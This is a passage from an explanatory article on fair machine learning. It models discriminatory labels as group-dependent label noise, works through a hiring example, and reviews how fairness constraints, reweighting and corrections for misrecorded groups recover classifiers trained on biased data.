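# Treating discriminatory labels as label noise in fair machine learning

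## What does it mean to treat a discriminatory label as a noisy one?

Fair machine learning is the study of how to build prediction systems that do not disadvantage people because of their sex, race or similar traits. Many prediction systems learn from past decisions, such as which applicants a company hired or which patients a doctor diagnosed. If prejudice shaped those decisions, a system that imitates them will reproduce it. One response is to treat an unjust decision as an error in the data that occurred with a certain probability, and to apply existing methods for learning from data with such errors. On this view, a qualified woman whom a company turned down is a positive example mislabeled as negative.

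### Classifiers and the labels they learn from

Supervised classification starts from examples for which an answer is already on file. Each example pairs a description of a person (the features, such as years of experience or test results) with a label. With two possible labels, 1 stands for the favourable class, such as "qualified", and 0 for the other. A learning algorithm then searches a set of classifiers, which are rules that turn features into a label, for the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes this principle, empirical risk minimisation, as the most important paradigm for learning. Given n examples with features x and labels y, the algorithm picks the rule h that minimises

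(1/n) × (number of examples with h(x) ≠ y).

The hope is that a low average error on the examples means a low probability of error on new people.

That hope depends on the labels being right. The true label, Y, is the label a person should have received, and usually nobody observes it. The observed label, Ỹ, is the one in the data. The group, G, is the protected attribute, such as sex or race. An algorithm that trains on the uncorrected data looks for the rule h with the lowest P(h(X) ≠ Ỹ), but the people who use the rule care about P(h(X) ≠ Y). The rule with the lowest value of one may not have the lowest value of the other.

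Medical records can mislabel some groups more often than others. In *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, Qian, Li and Chen (2026) studied 3,429 Americans aged 65 or over whom an algorithm had classified as having dementia, using data from a national survey. They searched insurance claims from three years before to one year after the survey interview that first indicated dementia, and found a diagnosis for 55.7% of the White participants, 49.1% of the Black participants and 46.1% of the Hispanic participants. A classifier trained on those claims would learn from data in which nearly half of the people with dementia are labeled as not having it, and more than half among Black and Hispanic patients. The algorithm's classifications are also estimates, and no clinician established when each person's dementia began. Qian and colleagues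 expect that if the algorithm's errors were equally common in every group, they would make the measured gap look smaller than it is.

The same problem arises in hiring. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, 2025) cites earlier findings that employers invite applicants with African American names to interviews much less often than applicants with White names. A screening model trained on those invitations uses them as its measure of a good applicant.

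### Flip rates and the transition matrix

To treat these errors as noise, one imagines that every person first has a true label and that a biased coin then decides whether the data show that label or its opposite. The probability of the opposite is the flip rate. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give each group g two of them:

- e1(g) = P(Ỹ = 0 | Y = 1, G = g), the share of true positives in the group that appear as negatives;
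- e0(g) = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g), the share of true negatives in the group that appear as positives.

In the dementia study, if late diagnoses count as misses, e1 is about 44% for White, 51% for Black and 54% for Hispanic participants. The study gives no estimate of e0, since everyone in the sample had dementia according to the survey.

A transition matrix is a table of one group's flip rates, with a row for each true label and a column for each observed label. Each row adds up to 1.

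| | Ỹ = 1 | Ỹ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | 1 − e1(g) | e1(g) |
| Y = 0 | e0(g) | 1 − e0(g) |

With two labels and two groups, four numbers describe the whole process. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan office that turns down 10% of the applicants from a poor neighbourhood who could repay, and makes no other mistakes. Here e1 is 0.1 for the poor neighbourhood and the other three numbers are zero. Wang and colleagues also require that e1(g) + e0(g) stay below 1. If the sum reached 1, qualified and unqualified people in that group would be equally likely to have a positive label, so the labels would contain no information about who is qualified.

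In this vocabulary, label bias means that the errors occur at different rates in different groups. Zhang and colleagues call labels biased if at least one group's transition matrix differs from the average over all groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) instead separates label bias from label noise, and keeps "noise" for generic disagreement between observed and intended labels. In the approach described here, label bias is one kind of noise, but calling the errors noise doesn't mean that they are innocent or that they cancel out. For example, if a prejudiced manager rejects four in ten qualified women, then e1 = 0.4 for women.

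### From uniform to instance-dependent noise

Noise models differ in what the probability of a label flip may depend on. The four relevant here are ordered so that each includes the previous one as a special case.

| Noise model | What the flip probability depends on |
|---|---|
| Uniform | nothing: one rate, η, for everyone |
| Class-conditional | the true label |
| Group-dependent | the true label and the group |
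| Instance-dependent | the true label, the group and the person's other features |

Uniform noise is the oldest of these models in learning theory. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed it in 1988 under the name random classification noise, and they showed why it does surprisingly little damage. Suppose a rule has true error R. It disagrees with the observed label in two cases: the label is right and the rule is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)R, or the label is wrong and the rule is right, which has probability η(1 − R). Together these give

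P(h(X) ≠ Ỹ) = η + (1 − 2η)R.

As long as η is below one half, a rule with a lower true error also has a lower expected error on the noisy labels, so an algorithm that ignores the noise still tends toward the rule with the lowest true error. It needs more data, because the noise multiplies the differences in error between rules by 1 − 2η. In the bound Diochnos proves, the number of examples needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η)².

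Class-conditional noise lets the two kinds of error have different rates. A cautious doctor, for example, may miss many illnesses but rarely diagnose one that isn't there. Under both uniform and class-conditional noise, every example of the same class has the same chance of a wrong label, a limitation noted in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026). Group-dependent noise lets the rate vary by group as well, but errors are still random among examples with the same group and true label. Learning theory could accommodate this model before anyone applied it to fairness. Diochnos describes a framework from the 1990s that divides the examples into a fixed number of regions, each with its own flip rate, and two groups with two true labels make four regions.

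Instance-dependent noise is the most realistic model and the hardest to work with, because the flip rate can differ for every person and can't be summarized in a small table. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, found that most algorithms of the time dealt with noise that doesn't depend on the features, because feature-dependent noise is so complex to model. Yet real discrimination often looks instance-dependent. In the dementia study, education accounted for 48.4% of the gap in timely diagnosis between Black and White participants and 61.9% of the gap between Hispanic and White participants. Once Qian and colleagues adjusted for education and income, the remaining differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. A table with one row of rates per racial group would give the correct average rate of missed diagnoses in each group but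 would still be wrong about which patients the doctors missed. The group-dependent model is therefore a deliberate simplification, and how well the methods built on it work depends on how closely it fits a given case.

### A running example

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job. In each group, half the applicants look strong on paper, and 75% of them are qualified. The other half look weak, and 25% of them are qualified. The base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, is thus 50% in both groups. Group A's labels are all correct. In group B, past assessors marked 40% of the qualified applicants as unqualified, at the same rate for those who looked strong and those who looked weak, but never marked an unqualified applicant as qualified. In the notation above, e1(B) = 0.4, and e0(B), e1(A) and e0(A) are all zero.

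| Applicants | Number | Truly qualified | Positive in the data | Share positive in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong | 500 | 375 | 375 | 75% |
| A, weak | 500 | 125 | 125 | 25% |
| B, strong | 500 | 375 | 225 | 45% |
| B, weak | 500 | 125 | 75 | 15% |

An algorithm that uses only the group and the strength of the application makes the fewest mistakes on these data by predicting the majority label in each row. In group A, it accepts the strong applicants and rejects the weak ones. In group B, it rejects everyone, because only 45% of even the strong applicants have positive labels.

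The example fits a model that *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) calls Labeling Bias, in which each true positive in the disadvantaged group is labeled negative with a fixed probability. The paper describes the same abrupt failure. As the flip rate rises from zero, the learned rule at first stays the same. Once positives become a minority in the region that the best rule would accept, the learned rule rejects the whole region. With the figures used here, this happens when 0.75 × (1 − e1) falls below one half, which means the flip rate e1 exceeds one third.

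Some of the surprising labels in the table are correct. A quarter of the strong applicants are unqualified, because an application does not reveal everything about a person. Blum and Stangl stress that, although the mathematics is similar, labels that differ from the best possible prediction are still true, and only those that the biased assessors changed are wrong. Even if every label were correct, the best possible predictor would have a 25% error rate in this example.

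Comparing two rules for group B shows how the flipped labels mislead the algorithm. The last column has the same number of wrong labels, 200 in 1,000, spread uniformly across qualified and unqualified applicants.

| Rule for group B | Errors on true labels | Errors on the observed labels | Expected errors under uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the strong | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Reject everyone | 500 | 300 | 500 |

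Rejecting everyone is actually twice as bad, but it looks better in the data. If the noise were uniform, the better rule would still look better, as Angluin and Laird's formula implies. The number of wrong labels is the same in both cases, so the harm comes from the direction of the errors.

The direction of such flips also matters when researchers add them to real datasets. In an experiment reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed a growing share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. In every dataset they examined, the share of the group's truly positive members whom the trained models recognised changed markedly. The flips also affected fairness considerably more than having too few members of the group in the data.

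Hiding the group from the algorithm works in the example because the same rule is best for both groups. With the groups pooled, 60% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones have a positive label, so the algorithm accepts the strong and rejects the weak. But one could learn that rule from group A alone. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives a more general reason to doubt this approach. An algorithm can often predict the protected attribute from other features, so deleting the attribute itself does little.

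### Four definitions of fairness

Researchers in fair machine learning compare statistics between groups to describe what is wrong with a classifier that rejects all of group B. Ŷ denotes the classifier's decision, and S denotes a risk score, an estimate of the probability that the label is positive. Four definitions of fairness recur throughout the literature on label bias.

- Demographic parity holds if the classifier accepts the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).
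- Equal opportunity holds if the true positive rate, the share of truly positive people whom the classifier accepts, is the same in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
- Equalized odds holds if the true positive rate and the false positive rate, the share of truly negative people whom the classifier accepts, are both the same in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for y = 0 and y = 1.
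- Group sufficiency holds if a given score corresponds to the same true probability in each group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every score s.

In the running example, the rule "accept the strong" satisfies the first three. It accepts 50% of each group, and its true positive rate is 75% and its false positive rate 25% in both. A score of 0.75 for strong applicants and 0.25 for weak ones satisfies group sufficiency. The classifier that learned from the observed labels has a true positive rate of 75% in group A and zero in group B.

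The definitions agree here because the base rates are equal, but they disagree when the base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, object to demographic parity because it would then forbid even a perfect classifier, one with Ŷ = Y for everybody. Their own two definitions always allow a perfect classifier, but like group sufficiency, they refer to the true label, which Hardt and colleagues assume the data contain. Where the labels are biased, only demographic parity can still be checked directly, since its formula contains no label.

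### The central idea

If unfairness entered through the labels, fair machine learning can treat it as learning theory treats label noise, by describing the errors with a transition matrix for each group and then trying to undo their effect. The goal is the classifier that ordinary training would have produced from the true labels. Adriaensen and colleagues describe it in similar terms, as minimising prediction error as if it were measured on unbiased data, with only biased data available for training. In the running example, success means accepting the strong applicants of group B even though most of them have a negative label.

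Jiang and Nachum (2019) gave an early statement of the idea in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*. They assume that unbiased labels exist but are unknown, and that an agent who tries to be accurate but is biased against certain groups has overwritten them. They observe that most earlier methods adjust the model and leave the data unchanged, although the bias is often in the data. Their correction reweights the examples, with weights derived from fairness constraints rather than flip rates. Wang and colleagues introduced flip rates explicitly two years later, and Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to group sufficiency.

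Someone who treats discriminatory labels as noisy and corrects for flipped labels must defend a factual claim about how often the labels are wrong, and for whom, whereas someone who imposes demographic parity must defend it as a goal. Adriaensen and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the competing definitions of fairness are contentious and partly incompatible. Yet the factual claim can be just as hard to settle. In their loan example, applicants from one district get lower credit ratings. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in repayment and part may reflect stereotypes about the people who live there, and it is impossible to tell from the ratings alone how large each part is.

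Even a classifier trained on the right labels does not satisfy every definition of fairness. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that, under reasonable conditions, training without any fairness constraint produces a score close to group sufficiency with respect to the training labels. They also proved that the closer the score is to the best possible one, the more strongly it violates the other standard criteria. Training on the true labels would therefore give approximate group sufficiency, but it would give equal acceptance rates only if the groups had similar base rates. If poor schooling had left fewer people in group B qualified, the true labels of those who were unqualified would be negative, and perfectly correcting the flipped labels would not change them.

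## How did earlier work derive remedies for corrupted labels from fairness constraints?

A fairness constraint is a condition, such as equal opportunity, that a classifier must satisfy while the learning algorithm minimises its errors. A constraint can never lower the number of errors on the training labels, because it leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. But if those labels are biased, the constraint may rule out the classifiers that look accurate only because of the bias, and can then lower the number of errors on the true labels.

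Three papers from 2019 apply fairness constraints to corrupted data. Blum and Stangl prove that training under equal opportunity can find the best classifier even if many labels in one group are wrong. Jiang and Nachum use fairness constraints to calculate a weight for each training example. *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, by Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, deals with data that list some people under the wrong group.

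### Equal opportunity with missing and flipped positives

Blum and Stangl address people who care only about accuracy. In their model, the data are reliable for group A but biased for group B. Each group's best rule, the one with the lowest true error, accepts a share p of the group, and p is the same for both groups. Everyone's true label differs from the best rule's prediction with the same probability, δ, so both groups have the same base rate, p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ. In the running example, p is 1/2, and δ is 0.25 because a quarter of the strong applicants are unqualified and a quarter of the weak ones are qualified.

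Bias then enters the data on group B in two steps:

1. Some people never appear in the data. A true positive stays with probability k1 and a true negative with probability k0. Qualified people might be missing for cultural reasons, for example, or because they had other options.
2. Each true positive who remains gets a negative label with probability e1. True negatives keep their correct labels.

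The running example has only flips, so k1 = k0 = 1 and e1 = 0.4.

The two groups may need different rules. If one rule were best for both, an algorithm could learn it from group A. In the running example, "strong" could mean good references in group A and good test results in group B, even though the example appears to use one rule for both. The counts would stay the same, but an algorithm could no longer learn from group A's data whom to accept in group B.

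Let r be group B's share of the population. The main theorem requires two inequalities:

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)k1(1 − 2e1) − δk0] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)k0 − δk1(1 − 2e1)] > 0

If both hold and the data are unlimited, the classifier with the fewest errors on the biased data, among those that satisfy equal opportunity on that data, is the best classifier for the true labels.

In the running example, r = 1/2, so the left-hand side of the first inequality is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25) = 0.20, and that of the second is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.60. Both are positive, so training under equal opportunity should recover the rule "accept the strong" in group B.

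### Counting the errors

With a single feature, each group has four possible rules: accept the strong, accept the weak, accept everyone or reject everyone. Equal opportunity compares the groups' true positive rates, which the algorithm has to compute from the observed labels. In group A, 375 of the 500 positives are strong, so "accept the strong" has a true positive rate of 75%. In group B, 225 of the 300 observed positives are strong, which is also 75%. The rates match because the flips affected strong and weak applicants equally often, reducing the number of positives without changing the share who were strong.

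The other rules also have the same rate in both groups, at 25% for accepting the weak, 100% for accepting everyone and 0% for rejecting everyone. Equal opportunity therefore requires the same rule in both groups.

| Rule in both groups | Errors in A | Errors on observed labels in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the strong | 250 | 350 | 600 |
| Reject everyone | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Accept everyone | 500 | 700 | 1,200 |
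| Accept the weak | 750 | 650 | 1,400 |

Without the constraint, the algorithm would accept the strong in group A and reject everyone in group B, making 550 errors. Under the constraint, it can reject everyone in B only if it also rejects everyone in A. Compared with accepting the strong in both groups, rejecting everyone would save 50 errors in B but add 250 in A, so the algorithm accepts the strong in both. The reliable labels in A outweigh the misleading ones in B.

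The two inequalities express the same comparison in general form. The first holds when the best rule has fewer observed errors than rejecting everyone, and the second when it has fewer than accepting everyone. Blum and Stangl prove that no other classifier needs to be considered. They start from any pair of classifiers that satisfies the constraint and show how to change it, without adding errors on the biased data, until it is only too strict or only too lenient compared with the best pair. Equal opportunity then requires it to be too strict, or too lenient, by the same amount in both groups. The number of errors changes linearly with that amount, so the minimum must lie at one end, which is either the best rule, rejecting everyone or accepting everyone.

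When flips are the only bias, the second inequality always holds and the first simplifies to

1 − 2δ > 2r × e1 × (1 − δ).

In the running example, this holds as long as e1 is below two thirds. Ordinary training fails at one third, so the constraint doubles the tolerable flip rate. Above two thirds, the result is worse than without a constraint, because the algorithm rejects everyone in group A as well. A smaller group B makes recovery easier. If B made up a third of the population, the constraint would work at any flip rate below 1.

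These guarantees depend on equal base rates. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic in some settings but point to evidence that it holds in others. For example, arrest rates for some alleged crimes differ sharply between groups even though the crimes are about equally common in each.

### Equalized odds and demographic parity

Equalized odds fails when labels are flipped because, unlike equal opportunity, it compares false positive rates, which the flips distort. In group A, the rule "accept the strong" accepts 125 of the 500 negatives, or 25%. In group B, 700 people are labeled negative, but 200 of them are qualified. The same rule accepts 275 of the 700, or 39%. The best rule therefore appears to violate equalized odds, and the algorithm must discard it.

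Only two pairs of the simple rules pass this test, accepting everyone in both groups or rejecting everyone in both. Rejecting everyone produces fewer observed errors, so the algorithm would choose that. A classifier that can make some decisions by lottery does better. It accepts the strong applicants in B, but in A it wrongly rejects one in 14 strong applicants and accepts three in 14 weak ones. This problem does not arise if positives are missing rather than mislabeled, because the remaining negatives are all genuine. Blum and Stangl prove that in this case equalized odds works under the same condition as equal opportunity.

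They are less convincing on demographic parity. They write that it has similar limitations under flipped labels as under missing positives, and leave it out of their summary table as inadequate. For missing positives, they do give a counterexample. Suppose the best rule is never wrong and accepts half of each group, but half of the positives in group B are missing from the data. The rule then accepts only a third of the people remaining in B but still half of group A, so it violates demographic parity on the data.

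Label flips, however, do not remove anyone from the data or change anyone's features. In the running example, "accept the strong" accepts 500 of the 1,000 people in each group, whatever their labels. Six pairs of rules satisfy demographic parity. Of these, accepting the strong in both groups has the fewest observed errors, 600, and rejecting everyone has the next fewest, 800. Training under demographic parity therefore finds the best rule too, so the remark is wrong for this case.

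### Reweighting the positives

Blum and Stangl also consider a remedy without a constraint on the classifier. They multiply the weight of each positive example in group B by a factor Z, chosen so that the ratio of positives to negatives becomes the same as in group A. With base rate b, the factor is

Z = [1 − b(1 − e1)] / [(1 − e1)(1 − b)].

In the running example, Z = 0.7/0.3 = 7/3. The same value follows directly from the data. Group A has 500 positives and 500 negatives, and group B has 300 and 700, so each positive in B must count 7/3 times. The strong applicants in B then have a positive weight of 525 and a negative weight of 275, while the weak ones have 175 and 425, so ordinary training on these weights accepts the strong applicants and rejects the weak ones.

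The weighted data give the right decisions, but the probabilities are still off. Among applicants in B, the weighted share of positives is 66% for the strong and 29% for the weak, while the true shares are 75% and 25%.

Reweighting can fail when some labels are flipped and some people are missing from the data. Suppose the best rule is never wrong, and 250 of 1,000 people in group B are truly positive. Half of those 250 receive negative labels, and two thirds of the 750 true negatives are missing from the data. That leaves 500 people, of whom 125 have positive labels. The share of positive labels is still a quarter, as in group A, so Z equals 1 and reweighting changes nothing. But half of the people the best rule would accept now have negative labels, so within group B that rule makes as many errors on the observed labels as rejecting everyone.

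Reweighting fails when the bias is slightly stronger. If 60% of the positives have negative labels and four fifths of the negatives are missing, 100 of the remaining 400 people have positive labels, which is again a quarter. But among the people who should be accepted, negative labels now outnumber positive ones by 150 to 100, so reweighted training would reject them all. Equal opportunity still leads to the best rule, provided that group B makes up less than five sixths of the population.

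### Extensions by Sharma and Deshpande

Blum and Stangl's proof relies on everyone having the same δ, which real data are unlikely to satisfy. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, found a more flexible proof. Let s be the true probability that a person with given features in group B is positive, and let c = k0/k1. The probability of a positive label in the biased data is

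(1 − e1)s / [(1 − c)s + c].

This formula increases with s, so the bias lowers people's chances of a positive label but never changes their order within the group. With flips alone, the formula reduces to (1 − e1)s, which turns 75% into 45% and 25% into 15% in the running example. An algorithm needs only the right cut-off in each group to recover the best rule.

The most accurate classifier under equal opportunity does use one cut-off per group. With flips alone, the cut-offs on the true probability are

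- group A: 1 / [2 − λ/P(Y = 1, G = A)];
- group B: 1 / [2(1 − e1) + λ/P(Y = 1, G = B)].

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that measures how strongly the constraint pulls the two groups together. The formulas only describe the classifier that constrained training produces. The algorithm does not have to calculate these cut-offs, which would require knowing e1.

Without a constraint, λ is zero, and the cut-offs in the running example are 0.5 in group A and 0.83 in group B. The cut-off in B excludes even the strong applicants, whose true probability is 0.75. With λ = 0.1, both cut-offs are 0.625. Any λ between about 0.03 and 0.17 gives the best rule, because it puts both cut-offs between 0.25 and 0.75.

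This argument leads to several stronger results:

- For the original model, the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.
- The inequalities remain sufficient if δ varies from person to person, as long as it never exceeds a bound below one half. That bound then takes the place of δ in the inequalities, and the base rates must still be equal.
- For an arbitrary population, the same inequalities suffice if one compares the result with a classifier that may abstain in uncertain cases. The constrained classifier agrees with it on everyone about whom it makes a decision, provided that the abstaining classifier itself satisfies equal opportunity on those people.

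Sharma and Deshpande also give conditions for demographic parity. When the only bias is flipped labels, these reduce to the same inequalities as for equal opportunity, and their values in the running example are again 0.20 and 0.60. This confirms that demographic parity can correct flipped labels. Their theorem is also meant to cover missing people, but in that case it seems to conflict with Blum and Stangl's counterexample, which satisfies both conditions. The proof assumes that a group's acceptance rate is the same before and after the bias, which is true of flips but generally false when people are missing.

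A further theorem applies to any population and any set of classifiers, including sets too simple to contain the best possible rule. It requires the most accurate classifier in the set to satisfy equal opportunity and to remain the most accurate under small changes in the label probabilities, measured by ε. With flips alone, the condition becomes r × e1 ≤ ε. The added generality makes the guarantee much weaker. In the running example, the best rule is robust for ε up to about 0.12, so the theorem covers flip rates only up to about 24%, although the constraint works for rates up to two thirds.

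Bias can also accumulate, for instance when data pass through several stages of a machine learning system. Sharma and Deshpande model this as repeated rounds of the same process. If 40% of the remaining positives in the running example flip in each round, 64% have flipped after two rounds and 78% after three. Equal opportunity can still repair the labels after two rounds but not after three. They caution that such simple models can't accurately represent historical and social biases.

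### Labels that are as accurate as the bias allows

Jiang and Nachum model the bias differently. Because their biased labeler still aims for accuracy, the observed labels are the closest to the truth that show a certain amount of bias. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a person's true probability of a positive label is y and the probability in the biased data is z, the divergence is

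z ln(z/y) + (1 − z) ln[(1 − z)/(1 − y)].

The model's assumptions are that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness constraint exactly, and that the biased labels have the smallest average divergence from the true labels of any labels that violate the constraint by a given amount.

One can then solve for the biased labels. Let c be the coefficient with which a person's positive label enters the constraint, and let λ be the Lagrange multiplier. For each person, the labeler minimises the divergence plus λcz. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives

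ln[z/(1 − z)] − ln[y/(1 − y)] + λc = 0,

and therefore

z/(1 − z) = y/(1 − y) × exp(−λc).

The bias multiplies each person's odds of a positive label by exp(−λc). For demographic parity, c depends only on the group, so this factor is the same for everyone in a group.

This differs from a fixed flip rate. Suppose the factor is 1 in group A and 1/3 in group B. The odds of a positive label for a strong applicant in B fall from 3 to 1, so the probability falls from 75% to 50%. For a weak applicant it falls from 25% to 10%. Group B has 300 positive labels, as in the running example, but a third of the qualified strong applicants have lost their positive labels, compared with 60% of the qualified weak ones. The labeler is therefore more likely to overlook a qualified person whose application looks weak. This is instance-dependent label noise, although a single number describes it.

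The correction reverses the multiplication. A positive example gets the weight exp(λc)/[1 + exp(λc)] and a negative one gets 1/[1 + exp(λc)], so their ratio is exp(λc). With a factor of 1/3, the ratio must be 3, so the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. The 250 positive and 250 negative labels of the strong applicants in B then have total weights of 187.5 and 62.5, and the weighted share of positives is 75%, as it should be. For the weak applicants, the total weights are 37.5 and 112.5, and the share is 25%.

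Jiang and Nachum prove that, in general, training on the weighted examples is equivalent to training on the true labels with a different mix of people. In the example, B has 500 strong applicants and 500 weak ones, but their total weights are now 250 and 150. This shift matters little for a flexible classifier, which can fit each kind of applicant separately.

### Tuning the weights

In practice nobody knows λ, so Jiang and Nachum find it by trial and error. For demographic parity, their algorithm repeats four steps:

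1. Measure how far each group's acceptance rate is from the overall rate.
2. Raise the coefficient λ of any group whose rate is too low, and lower it for any group whose rate is too high.
3. Compute new weights from the coefficients.
4. Train the classifier again on the weighted examples.

Suppose we apply this procedure to the original running example, with its 40% flips, and adjust the weights only in group B. At first, the classifier accepts half of group A and nobody in group B. The overall acceptance rate is 0.25, so group B's rate is 0.25 too low. With the step size of 1 that Jiang and Nachum use, λ becomes 0.25, and positives in B count exp(0.25) ≈ 1.28 times as much as negatives. The strong applicants' 225 positive labels then have a total weight of 225 × 1.28 ≈ 289, which exceeds the 275 of their negative labels. The next classifier accepts the strong applicants in both groups, so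 the gap disappears and the weights stop changing. The resulting decisions are right here even though fixed flip rates violate the KL assumption.

Equal opportunity and equalized odds are harder to use because they are defined in terms of true labels, so the algorithm measures violations with the observed labels instead. For equalized odds, it also uses separate coefficients for positives and negatives.

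Jiang and Nachum prove that, given the correct coefficients, the classifier approaches the true label probabilities as the data grow. But the guaranteed rate is slow. With D features, the bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4 + 2D)), where n is the number of examples. With ten features, halving the bound requires about 17 million times as much data. Their proof also does not show that the loop finds the correct coefficients.

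They tested the method on five standard datasets with four definitions of fairness. The fourth, which they call disparate impact, is demographic parity for a classifier that cannot see the group. They compared the method with one that adjusts the cut-offs after training, one that adds the constraint to the training loss, and ordinary logistic regression. Their method had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of the 20 comparisons, including all five for demographic parity. The table shows the results for demographic parity.

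| Dataset and task | Error, ordinary training | Error, reweighted | Violation, ordinary training | Violation, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing: will a customer subscribe? | 9.41% | 9.63% | 0.0349 | 0.0056 |
| COMPAS: will a defendant reoffend? | 31.49% | 35.44% | 0.2045 | 0.0155 |
| Communities and Crime: is the crime rate high? | 11.62% | 30.06% | 0.4211 | 0.0107 |
| German credit: is a person a good risk? | 24.85% | 25.15% | 0.0766 | 0.0137 |
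| Adult: does a person earn over $50,000? | 14.15% | 16.51% | 0.1173 | 0.0037 |

These figures show that the method enforces the constraint, often with only a small loss of accuracy, but they don't show that it recovers the true labels. The errors are measured against the labels in the datasets, which may be biased. For example, the error on Communities and Crime more than doubles, and nobody can tell from the data how much of that increase reflects real mistakes.

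Jiang and Nachum also ran an experiment in which the true labels were known. They took MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". They then tuned the weights until the classifier predicted "2" for 10% of images, the correct share. Its accuracy on the true test labels was 97.00%, compared with 88.18% for ordinary training on the changed labels, 94.05% for the best rival method and 97.85% for training on the true labels. The method closed most of the gap between training on changed labels and training on true ones, even though the label changes were random and did not follow the KL model. But the constraint also supplied valuable information, the true frequency of the digit. With hiring or medical data, the corresponding frequency would have to be assumed.

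### When the data list the wrong group

Lamy and colleagues assume that the labels are correct but a person's recorded group is sometimes wrong. Survey respondents may hide their ethnicity for fear of discrimination, or an organisation may change some entries to protect people's privacy. A fairness constraint that uses the recorded groups then compares the wrong sets of people.

They borrow a model from research on label noise, in which each recorded group is a mixture of the two true groups. Suppose a share α of the people recorded in group A really belong to B, and a share β of those recorded in B really belong to A, with α + β below 1. The misrecorded people must be typical of their true group. Let L(A) and L(B) be the rates at which a classifier accepts the true groups. The acceptance rates in the recorded groups are then

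- recorded A: (1 − α)L(A) + αL(B);
- recorded B: βL(A) + (1 − β)L(B).

Subtracting one from the other gives

recorded gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap.

The errors in the records thus shrink every measured gap by a factor that does not depend on the classifier. Keeping the true gap to at most τ therefore requires keeping the recorded gap to at most τ(1 − α − β). The rest of the training can stay the same, and any existing method with an adjustable tolerance will work.

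Suppose a classifier accepts 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and 15% of the people recorded in each group belong to the other. It then accepts 47% of recorded A and 33% of recorded B. The recorded gap is 14 percentage points, which is 0.7 times the true gap of 20. Keeping the true gap within 10 points therefore requires a tolerance of 7 points on the recorded gap. A tolerance of 10 would allow a true gap of up to 14.3 points. If the gap must be exactly zero, no correction is necessary, because the recorded gap is zero whenever the true gap is zero, and only then.

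The factor depends on group sizes as well as on how often the records are wrong. Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200, and each person has a 15% chance of being recorded in the wrong group. Recorded B then contains 170 people from B and 120 from A, so β is 41%, while α is 4%. The recorded gap is therefore 0.54 times the true gap.

For equal opportunity, the same formula applies only to people whose true label is positive, with α and β measured among them. The formula also requires that the classifier not use the recorded group to make decisions.

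Lamy and colleagues tested the method on two datasets under demographic parity. On COMPAS, with 7,918 people, they changed each person's recorded race with a probability of 15%. Training with the rescaled tolerance kept the true gap close to the intended limit and reduced accuracy slightly compared with training on the correct records. With the original tolerance, the true gap clearly exceeded the limit. An alternative that first tried to clean up the group records lost much more accuracy.

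The second dataset contains 3,738 law students, and the task is to predict who will pass the bar exam. Here the errors went in one direction only, at a rate of 20%, as if some members of one group had concealed their membership. The method again came close to the intended limit. It also worked when given a somewhat inaccurate error rate, which matters because the rate usually has to be estimated. The results are averages over only three random splits of the data, and the theory covers a single attribute with two values. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) presents a framework for several attributes with more than two values each.

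### What the constraint adds

None of these methods uses a label flip rate in training. Blum and Stangl's inequalities contain e1, but only to determine whether the result holds, and their algorithm doesn't use it. They can get the reweighting factor by comparing the shares of positives in the two groups. Jiang and Nachum adjust their coefficients until the constraint holds. Lamy and colleagues need error rates for the group records, but they take the labels as given.

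The two methods that repair labels use the fairness constraint to supply information missing from the data. They assume that it correctly describes how the true labels, or the best classifier, would treat the two groups, and they look for a classifier consistent with it. If this assumption is false, the data will not show it. For example, the dataset would be identical if every label in the running example were correct and only 45% of the strong applicants and 15% of the weak ones in group B were qualified. A classifier trained under equal opportunity would still accept the strong applicants in B, making 350 real mistakes in that group, whereas rejecting everyone in it would make 300.

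## What does a fairness check on flipped labels say about the true labels?

Equal opportunity and equalized odds depend on the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR), but an auditor can usually compute these rates only from the observed labels. For example, an employer auditing a hiring model can count how many applicants with a positive label the model accepts, but not how many qualified applicants it accepts. If the label flips follow the group-dependent model, simple formulas relate the observed rates to the true ones.

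### Two ways of counting the same errors

A flip rate divides the number of wrong labels by the number of people with a given true label. The formulas below instead use contamination rates, which divide the same number by the number of people with a given observed label:

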